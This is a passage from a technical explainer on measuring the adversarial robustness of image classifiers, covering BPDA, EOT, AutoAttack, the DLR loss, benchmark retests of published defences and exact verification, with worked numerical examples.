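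Many defences process the picture before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression, and return something close to the original. If g is the processing step and g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ the gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

The earlier two-pixel example shows why such a rough approximation can work. The margin was 2a − b − 0.4, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. Suppose a defence first rounds both values to the nearest tenth. The true gradient is then zero at the original picture, so ordinary PGD doesn't move. BPDA uses the gradient of the unrounded margin, so it lowers a and raises b. After one step of 0.04, the values are 0.46 and 0.44, which still round to 0.5 and 0.4. After two steps, they are 0.42 and 0.48, which round to 0.4 and 0.5, so the margin is −0.1 and the label is wrong.

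The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well worked much worse, and didn't work at all against PixelDefend.

The designers of thermometer encoding wrote their own attack for the encoded inputs. Against it, a network kept 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, and Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained only against the weaker attack.

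PixelDefend cleans up each picture through a long sequence of network evaluations. Gradients passed back through so many operations tend to shrink towards zero or grow out of control, and the designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical. BPDA doesn't need those gradients, and it reduced accuracy to 9%, from the 46% the designers had reported for PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier.

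Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce, held up better. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged, but the real version searches imperfectly and alters them, so the attack failed. BPDA then succeeded on only 45% of the samples. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore depends on a flaw in the defence's search and might disappear under a better attack.

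### Averaging over randomness

When a defence uses random numbers, its gradient is random too, and one sample of it may point the wrong way. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average result instead. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

When a defense is randomized, the attacker can estimate the true gradient by averaging several gradients computed at the same point. Suppose one entry of the true gradient is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single sample has the right sign 63% of the time, the average of ten samples 85%, and the average of twenty 93%. PGD can still work with some wrong signs because it takes many steps.

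Stochastic activation pruning is a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced accuracy to 0%. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabeled the altered picture ten times out of ten, accuracy was below 10%.

The designers of random resizing and padding had tested it by attacking a small fixed set of random patterns, and reported 32.8% accuracy on pictures the network originally classified correctly. They called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". But an attacker doesn't need to try every pattern, because an altered picture that fools the network under a moderate number of random draws usually fools it under new ones too. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

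A later case is JEM-10, one of three versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that Croce and Hein retested as a randomised defence. These are the robust accuracies at 8/255:

| Version | Reported | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

Randomness has little effect on JEM-0, so Croce and Hein attacked it with five restarts and no averaging. They then tested JEM-1 and JEM-10 on the same altered pictures. In the reported figures, JEM-10 is 27.8 percentage points more robust than JEM-0. In the retest, the difference is 3.6 points, and an attack aimed directly at JEM-10 might reduce it further. Nearly all of the apparent advantage came from the difficulty of attacking JEM-10 directly. At the smaller budget of 4/255, JEM-10's robust accuracy fell from a reported 72.6% to 47.97%.

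The robust accuracy of randomised defences does not always fall this far. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step when they attacked the others they tested. Robust accuracy fell only from 51.48% to 45.56% for a defence by Wang and colleagues, but from 52.8% to 26.3% for one by Yang and colleagues.

To find out whether randomness is defeating the attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers to one value and attacking the resulting deterministic network. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and measure how the success rate changes.

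### Steps that are too few, too small or too large

PGD can also fail on a model with good gradients if the step size is badly chosen. With a step size of ε/100, 20 steps from the original image can change each pixel value by at most ε/5, so the attack only tests robustness at ε/5, even though the reported budget is ε. Steps that are too large can jump back and forth over the adversarial examples.

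Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found examples of such mistakes in published work. One defence, which trains several networks to disagree with each other, kept 48% accuracy under the 10-step PGD attack that its designers had used, but 0% with 100 steps. The evaluation of another defence had used PGD steps proportional to the gradient instead of normalising them, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps. One of that defence's detectors kept 77% accuracy under this attack, but only 1% once Pintor and colleagues restored the normalisation and raised the number of steps from 50 to 100.

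Athalye and colleagues don't consider a defence more robust just because an attacker needs more steps to break it. If two defences are equally robust, but finding an adversarial example takes one second for one and ten seconds for the other, they don't count the extra time as added robustness.

### Sanity checks

The true robust accuracy is unknown, so an evaluator can't compare a result with it. Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for results that a properly working attack could not produce.

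As noted earlier, an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one has probably got stuck or contains a mistake.

A larger budget should break more samples, so a success rate that falls as the budget grows shows that the search is missing adversarial examples. The evaluator has to check the raw results, because counting each success again at all larger budgets hides any drop in the rate. Athalye and colleagues add that a success rate that stays nearly flat over a large increase in the budget is also suspicious.

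A very large budget should reduce accuracy to chance or below. On CIFAR-10, changes of 0.2 make most pictures unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same solid grey, so a ten-class network can be right on at most a tenth of a balanced test set. If a model keeps 40% accuracy at that budget, the attack has failed. With no limit, the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so the attack should always succeed. This check is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how robust the model really is.

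Gradient-free attacks should not beat white-box PGD, because they use only the model's outputs, while PGD also uses its gradients. When they do, the gradients are probably misleading. The same applies to transfer attacks, which make adversarial examples on another model. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' own results, where their white-box attack left 80% accuracy but adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network left only 67%. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks sample by sample, because PGD may win on average and still miss samples that a weaker attack breaks. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images. If any of these succeed where PGD failed, the PGD attack needs to be improved.

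A defence that fails this check by a small margin can still be useful. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to two points below its accuracy under PGD, which is only a small correction to the robustness estimate.

A model can pass this check without being robust, because gradient-free attacks have weaknesses too. They often need more than 100,000 queries per image, and an evaluator who allows far fewer will see PGD do much better. Many also need the model's confidence values, so they fail if a defence hides or rounds them, and most fail against randomised models. On JEM-10, Square Attack left 79.32% accuracy, so the reported 47.6% would have looked like the result of a strong attack, although the retest left less than 10%.

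Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item on it.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues observed that researchers had mostly neglected such guidelines because they were hard to apply. They cite 13 defences, published after the guidelines appeared, whose evaluations still overestimated robustness. Their response was a set of six indicators that a program can compute from the attack itself:

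1. Unavailable gradient: the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
2. Unstable loss: the loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 random points very close to the picture.
3. Silent success: the attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later picture that the model classifies correctly.
4. Incomplete optimisation: the best loss so far was still improving in the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total range.
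5. Transfer failure: the altered picture fools the substitute model used to compute gradients, but not the defended model.
6. Unlimited attack failure: the attack fails even without a budget.

Each indicator has a remedy, such as BPDA for an unavailable gradient or EOT for an unstable loss. Silent success was a programming problem in the PGD code of four of the most popular attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

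The researchers tested the indicators on 100 samples for each of seven defences:

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradient, unlimited attack failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack failure | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable loss, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
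| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack failure | 48% | 0% |
| Detector with tiny PGD steps | Incomplete optimisation, transfer failure, unlimited attack failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack failure | 75% | 3% |

Defensive distillation makes gradients vanish by training the network to be extremely confident. Attacking the logits instead of the probabilities fixed this. The k-winners-take-all network is deterministic, but its loss is so jagged that neighbouring points have unrelated gradients. Averaging over 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the image smoothed the loss. Two indicators still fired after the corrections, so even the 9% figure is probably too high.

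With only 100 samples, a result of 0% is compatible with a rate of up to about 3% on the full test set, but sampling error can't explain drops of 32 to 94 points. A more serious limitation is that Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown that the defences' original evaluations were wrong. The results show that the indicators detect known failures, but are little evidence of how often they would detect new ones. As a control, they also attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator fired on either. Two networks are too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

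That rate matters for the most surprising result from Pintor and colleagues. They ran improved versions of PGD on six more recent defences, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten samples for each defence. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that the attack can get stuck on these networks, since an unlimited attack should always succeed. But an unlimited attack moves much further from the original picture than one with a budget of 8/255, and it may get stuck in places that the limited attack never reaches. They do not report a lower robust accuracy for any of the six, so the indicator is a reason to try other attacks on these defences but does not refute the robust accuracy originally reported for them.

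### Can the path of the attack reveal more?

In the study of small Fashion-MNIST networks mentioned earlier, Durgule examined whether the attack's progress from step to step shows how robust a network is. The study trained one network design in three ways, with these results under its 20-step PGD attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
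| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule also recorded a single run of the attack on each of 3,000 clean-correct samples per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. The number of steps before each sample was misclassified distinguished the networks better. The normally trained network misclassified most samples at the first step, and the network trained at ε = 0.1 did so at various steps. The network trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many samples correctly at the end of the attack. Durgule concludes that steps to failure reflect robustness more directly than the loss does.

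The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves and the steps to failure come from attacks at ε = 0.1. At that budget the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so we would expect similar loss curves. The 60-point gap appears at a budget for which the paper shows no curves. The steps to failure can't differ very much at 0.1 either, because most of the samples each network classifies correctly without an attack survive even three restarts (about 85% on one network and 89% on the other, dividing robust by clean accuracy).

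This single-author study covers only one small network on one dataset, but it provides a counterexample by showing that an average loss curve at one budget may not predict robust accuracy at a larger one. It can't establish that steps to failure are a better measure in general. That would require curves recorded at 0.2 and tests on other networks and datasets.

Counting steps to failure also can't detect false robustness, because the count comes from the same attack as the robust accuracy. If a network's gradients are zero, every sample it classified correctly before the attack survives all 20 steps, and the network looks as robust as possible. Durgule did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack on these networks, so the 68.24% may be too high.

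## How much lower do stronger attacks push the figures?

To check whether PGD has missed adversarial examples, an evaluator can run a stronger attack on the same images and measure how far accuracy falls below the PGD figure. The drop is usually two to six percentage points for adversarially trained networks. For defences that mask their gradients, it can exceed 30 points and move a defence from the top of a ranking to near the bottom. Most of the stronger attacks are variants of PGD with a different step size, loss or target.

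### Auto-PGD

The best step size for PGD varies between networks, so a fixed choice will suit some defences badly. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust the step size as it runs, which leaves the user only the number of steps to choose. For an L-infinity budget, it works as follows:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, so that one step can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
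2. Take sign steps as in PGD, but with momentum. Each move is 75% of the new step plus 25% of the previous move, and the attack projects the result back onto the budget.
3. Keep a copy of the picture with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if either of two conditions holds. One is that the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. The other is that the attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its highest loss since then.
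5. After halving, return to the saved picture and continue from there.

The attack explores the whole allowed region with large early steps, then searches around the best point with smaller ones. The checkpoints become more frequent as the run goes on, and with 100 steps they come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint up to 93, its last few steps have size ε/64.

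The condition on the highest loss detects searches that cycle without making progress. Suppose the loss repeatedly goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. It rises in three out of four steps, exactly 75%, so the other condition does not apply, even though the loss never exceeds 4.

Because the checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of steps, a run with more steps explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Stopping a 1,000-step run after 100 steps therefore gives a weaker result than a run planned for 100 steps, so an evaluator testing for convergence should start a new run for each number of steps.

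Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the CW loss (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) and 35 with a new loss called DLR. These are the average robust accuracies, with the fixed-step version that most often did best:

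| Loss | PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adjusting the step size lowered the average by one or two points. With Auto-PGD, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 5.5 points, so the choice of loss mattered more. Auto-PGD did worse than a fixed step mainly on the few networks where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

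### The DLR loss

Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a network's logits are very large, even though the size of the logits does not affect its decisions. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence. If z_y is the correct logit and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three highest logits in order, then:

DLR = −(z_y − the highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is positive when the label is correct, so the loss is negative for correct labels and positive for wrong ones. Multiplying every logit by a positive number c multiplies both differences by c, which cancels out of the ratio. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither difference. Scaling or shifting the logits in these ways therefore changes neither the loss nor its gradient with respect to the input.

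The frog picture with logits of 5 for frog, 3 for deer and 0 for the other classes has a DLR loss of −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0), or −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, whereas the same scaling made the cross-entropy gradient round to zero.

The denominator has to include the third-highest logit, so the loss needs at least three classes. If the denominator were the gap between the top two logits, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified picture, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. A targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit of a chosen class t. For a similar reason, its denominator is z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2.

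Like DLR, the CW loss is a difference of logits, and it works about as well on most networks. But on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so Croce and Hein consider DLR the safer choice. DLR does not help when the network's output jumps between values, because the logits then have no useful gradient.

### Attacking every wrong class in turn

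An untargeted attack can also fail by heading for the wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrated this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. To put numbers on their example, let the attacker change the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and let class 0 be correct:

z₁ − z₀ = 0.5δ − 0.6

z₂ − z₀ = −0.7δ − 0.6

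The CW loss here is the larger of two differences, the class 1 logit minus the true class's logit and the class 2 logit minus the true class's logit. The class 1 difference peaks at −0.1, at δ = 1, so no allowed perturbation makes the model predict class 1. The class 2 difference reaches 0.1 at δ = −1, where the model misclassifies the sample. If PGD starts at a positive δ, the class 1 difference is larger, so the attack moves right and gets stuck at −0.1. If it starts at a negative δ, it moves left and succeeds. One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time.

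A multi-targeted attack runs PGD once for each wrong class t, with z_t − z_y as the loss. In the example, the run for class 2 always moves left, so it succeeds from any starting point. Gowal and colleagues proved that if a network is linear within the budget and an adversarial example exists, one of the runs will find it from any starting point. Each difference between two logits is then linear, so gradient steps lead to its maximum from anywhere.

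On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could break. When the attacker could reach only one of the two wrong classes, PGD succeeded on 92.39%. This suggests that ordinary PGD is least reliable on good classifiers, where an attacker can reach few wrong classes.

Deep networks are not linear, but adversarially trained ones tend to be close to linear near their training pictures. Gowal and colleagues tested both methods with the same number of gradient steps per picture:

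| Network | Steps per picture | Ordinary PGD | Multi-targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

Multi-targeted PGD was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on MNIST. The MNIST network was further from linear, so many restarts with a single loss were a better use of the steps. With this much computation, the choice of method made little difference to either network's accuracy.

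The multi-targeted attack made more difference to a comparison between two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra blocks for removing adversarial noise. The network with the extra blocks looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under the multi-targeted attack.

### AutoAttack and its four parts

Any single attack may fail on a particular defence, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack:

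- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat, and moves towards it. It also takes 100 steps for each of nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that alters square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

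The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original picture. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, these are all the wrong classes. Every setting is fixed, so two evaluators who test the same network should get nearly the same result.

The four attacks fail on different networks. These are the robust accuracies they left on four CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of about 8/255:

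| Network | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

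Running only cross-entropy Auto-PGD on the Pang network would have given a robust accuracy of 89.48%, when the network has none. On the k-winners-take-all network, whose output jumps as the image changes, FAB broke no images and Square Attack did better than any gradient method. Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. Across all the deterministic networks in the study, it was at most 12 percentage points behind the best attack, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

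AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it, so an evaluator can run them one after another and skip pictures that are already broken. On the Mądry network, cross-entropy Auto-PGD leaves 4,475 unbroken out of the 8,714 pictures that the network classifies correctly without an attack, so the slower attacks need to run on only about half as many. The order of the attacks affects the running time and the accuracy after each stage, but not the final figure. The stage accuracies therefore do not show how strong each attack is by itself.

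### The retest of 49 published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers and compared the results with the published robust accuracies. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for every model but one. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8. The median drop, calculated from their results, was about 4 points.

The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, which had a published accuracy of 52.81% and scored 52.84% under AutoAttack. They had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. A thorough PGD attack could therefore match AutoAttack on this network, but it required much more computation.

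The retest also changed the order of the defences. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested with a budget of 8/255, these five moved as follows:

| Network | Published accuracy | Published rank | AutoAttack accuracy | AutoAttack rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.30% | 9 | 56.03% | 2 |
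| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

Zhang and Xu's network beat the Mądry network by more than 21 points on the published figures but was 7.6 points worse under AutoAttack. Of the five networks with the highest published figures, only the one by Carmon and colleagues was still in the top five under AutoAttack. That network and the one by Alayrac and colleagues both used adversarial training with additional data.

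For the Zhang and Xu network, most of the drop in accuracy came from replacing the cross-entropy loss and targeting each wrong class. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 71.40% accuracy, higher than the published figure, so the automatic step size did not help. Replacing cross-entropy with untargeted DLR lowered accuracy to 49.40%, and targeting each wrong class lowered it to 37.54%. Adding the other attacks lowered it by only a further 1.1 points.

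These results reflect how researchers tested defences up to 2020, before AutoAttack was available, so they don't estimate the error in newer papers that use it.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is only a minimum test

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. The designers had all tried to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still found ways around all thirteen. Some of their methods worked on several defences, but none would have been enough for all of them, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

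Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. A good result does not prove that a defence is robust, because the four attacks may be poorly suited to it.

Thermometer encoding would leave three of AutoAttack's four parts without useful gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, would still work to some extent, but a designer could obstruct it by hiding the model's confidence values. BPDA defeated thermometer encoding with a substitute function designed for that defence.

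Even when AutoAttack reveals a weak defence, the measured accuracy may still be too high. Croce and Hein attacked the k-winners-take-all network using Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten restarts. Accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 18.50% under standard AutoAttack on the full test set.

Designers can also overfit to a fixed public test. If a team tries fifty variants of a defence and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score, it may have chosen one for which these four attacks happen to miss adversarial examples that exist. An adaptive attack designed after the defence is finished avoids this problem.

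### AttackBench

Papers introducing new attacks usually give evidence that they beat older ones, but the comparisons use different networks, budgets and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

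Their score, called optimality, covers all perturbation budgets together. For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area under the curve. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner, so its area is smaller. They also build a combined curve from the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each picture. The score is:

optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − A) / (ρ × ε₀ − A*)

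ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks leave zero accuracy, A is the area for the attack being scored, and A* is the area for the combined attacks. Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, so that ρ × ε₀ is 9. If the combined attacks have an area of 3 and the attack being scored has an area of 4, its optimality is 5/6, or 83%. An attack that finds the smallest known change for every picture scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

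Like Dong and colleagues, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which PGD succeeded on each picture. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and untargeted Auto-PGD 97.5%. The best implementation of ordinary PGD came fourth, scoring between 90.8% and 94.6%, and took less than half as long as either Auto-PGD attack. The one-step FGSM attack scored 62.9%. On ImageNet, an iterative attack much like ordinary PGD scored 98%, and untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97%.

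The software used to run an attack could matter more than the choice of attack. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code but only about 26% with the version in the ART library. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. For L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version scored 97% and the original only 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy by default in this case, while AdvLib used DLR.

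No attack scored 100% in any of the main comparisons, which supports combining several. But the score is relative to the attacks tested, so if all 102 implementations miss the same adversarial examples, the combined curve misses them too. The limit on passes also penalises attacks that need many restarts, so the ranking is most useful to someone with a similar limit.

### Nearly the same result for less computation

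AutoAttack is expensive, and two recent studies tried to get close to its results with about 100 gradient steps per picture. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changed the loss again. Their probability-margin loss is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus the probability of the correct class:

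PM = p_max − p_y

The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients. The untargeted gradient, with weight p_y, pushes the picture away from the correct class, and the targeted gradient, with weight p_max, pulls it towards the leading wrong class. The attack mostly pushes away from the correct class while the network is still confident in it, and pulls more towards the wrong class as that class catches up.

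The full attack takes 25 steps using only one of the two probabilities, then 75 steps using the whole loss. In each stage, the step size falls smoothly from 2ε towards zero.

Xie and colleagues ran the attack on 29 of the highest-ranked adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The accuracy it measured was within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on every network. On one ImageNet network, it took 718 seconds, compared with 766 for ordinary PGD and 22,328 for AutoAttack on the same images. Adding targeted Auto-PGD brought the accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's on all 29 networks, and the combined attack took about a quarter of AutoAttack's time.

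The probability-margin loss uses probabilities, so its gradient can vanish when the logits are very large, as with cross-entropy. These tests would not reveal that weakness. The attack may work very well on top leaderboard networks and still fail on a defence that masks its gradients.

Xie and colleagues also used the attack on a million pictures selected from a collection of captioned web images. These pictures have no ImageNet labels, so an attack succeeded if it changed the network's original answer. By this measure, the robustness of five leading ImageNet networks fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test pictures to below 19%. A likely reason is that many of the web pictures do not clearly belong to any ImageNet class, so the networks' answers were easy to change. The number of pictures does not explain the fall, since even a random sample of 10,000 would have a standard error of less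 than half a percentage point. The result shows how much robustness can depend on the source of the pictures, but it is not a corrected estimate of robust accuracy on ImageNet.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (ESANN, April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity start Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and then switch to untargeted DLR. An improved version adds a few steps that push the picture away from an unlikely class, the one with the tenth-highest logit, before the DLR steps. Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy worked worse than using DLR alone.

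Al-Najjar and Jelasity compared the improved version with targeted Auto-PGD in twelve tests on robust networks. Accuracy under the improved version was at most 0.18 points higher in eleven tests and 0.70 points higher in the other, which used pictures of house numbers. In the eight tests that ran each attack once, targeted Auto-PGD took five to eight times as long. They suggest replacing untargeted DLR in AutoAttack with their hybrid, but the version of AutoAttack described above already uses targeted DLR, so the change would mainly save time.

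### When plain PGD is enough

Both of these studies tested the same CIFAR-10 network, with a clean accuracy of 92.44%, so their results can be combined to show what each improvement gains and costs. Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured the hybrid and targeted Auto-PGD, and Xie and colleagues the rest:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Gradient steps per picture |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.31% | 100 |
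| PGD, DLR | 68.31% | 100 |
| Hybrid Auto-PGD, improved version | 67.44% | about 100 |
| Probability-margin attack | 67.33% | 100 |
| AutoAttack | 67.31% | 1,900, plus 5,000 queries |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 67.29% | 900 |
| Probability-margin attack and targeted Auto-PGD | 67.20% | 1,000 |

The strongest attack lowered accuracy by 3.1 points more than PGD did, and 2 of those points came from changing the loss, which requires no extra computation. The 0.02-point difference between AutoAttack and targeted Auto-PGD amounts to two images and could easily come from different random starts.

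Plain PGD's error was similar on most of the other networks. On 27 of the 29 networks that Xie and colleagues tested, PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy 2.0 to 5.5 points higher than AutoAttack's. Nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks ranked in the same order under both attacks. The tenth, which blends the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one, ranked first under PGD, with 74.96%, but third under AutoAttack, with 68.06%.

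Plain PGD is therefore adequate for checking during development whether adversarial training is working. It is also adequate for comparing versions of one network trained in similar ways, if their results differ by more than a few points, and for rejecting a defence that it breaks. A team needs a stronger test if it wants to claim a small improvement or has added a new component to the network.

There is little reason to use cross-entropy alone, even for quick tests, since a second run with DLR takes only 100 more steps. An evaluator can also run AutoAttack on a few hundred random test images and compare the results with PGD's on the same images. If AutoAttack succeeds on many images where PGD failed, the PGD result for the full test set is also unreliable.

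## How close can an attack-based figure come to the true robust accuracy?

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. To find out how far below it the true value could lie, researchers need a lower bound too, which they get from certificates. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular picture makes the network misclassify it. The share of test pictures with a certificate is the network's certified accuracy. For the same network, pictures and budget:

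certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, certifies 600 of 1,000 pictures, and the network misclassifies another 350, either from the start or under attack. The other 50 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 65%. A better verifier or attack could settle the undecided pictures.

### Exact verification

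A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches between passing its input on and returning zero. An exact verifier uses this to check every allowed version of a picture without listing them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute the range of inputs that each unit can receive within the budget. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit behaves linearly. Otherwise, the verifier has to consider both cases. For a unit with input z between l and u and output y, it adds a switch s and these constraints:

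y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1

Setting s to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting s to 1 forces y to equal z. A standard solver then either finds an adversarial example, meaning an allowed picture that gives a wrong class the highest logit, or proves that none exists.

The earlier two-pixel network with one ReLU unit is small enough to verify by hand. Its margin is 2a − b − 0.4 − 10 × max(0, a − 0.52), and the original picture has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. With ε = 0.04, a lies between 0.46 and 0.54, so the unit can be off or on. While it is off, the lowest margin is 0.08, at a = 0.46 and b = 0.44. While it is on, the lowest is 0.04, at a = 0.54 and b = 0.44. Both are positive, so the picture is robust at this ε. With ε = 0.05, the lowest margin with the unit on is −0.05, so verification finds the adversarial example that PGD missed when it started from the original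 picture.

With k units that can switch, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, although a good solver rules out most of them in groups. The number of switching units depends on how the network was trained. Tjeng et al. compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 units. The one trained on a provable bound had 121 units per picture that might switch, and verification took 3.5 seconds per picture. The adversarially trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds. The largest network they verified had 107,496 units, but it too had been trained on a provable bound. The method also works only on networks built from piecewise-linear parts, such as ReLU units.

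### Bound propagation

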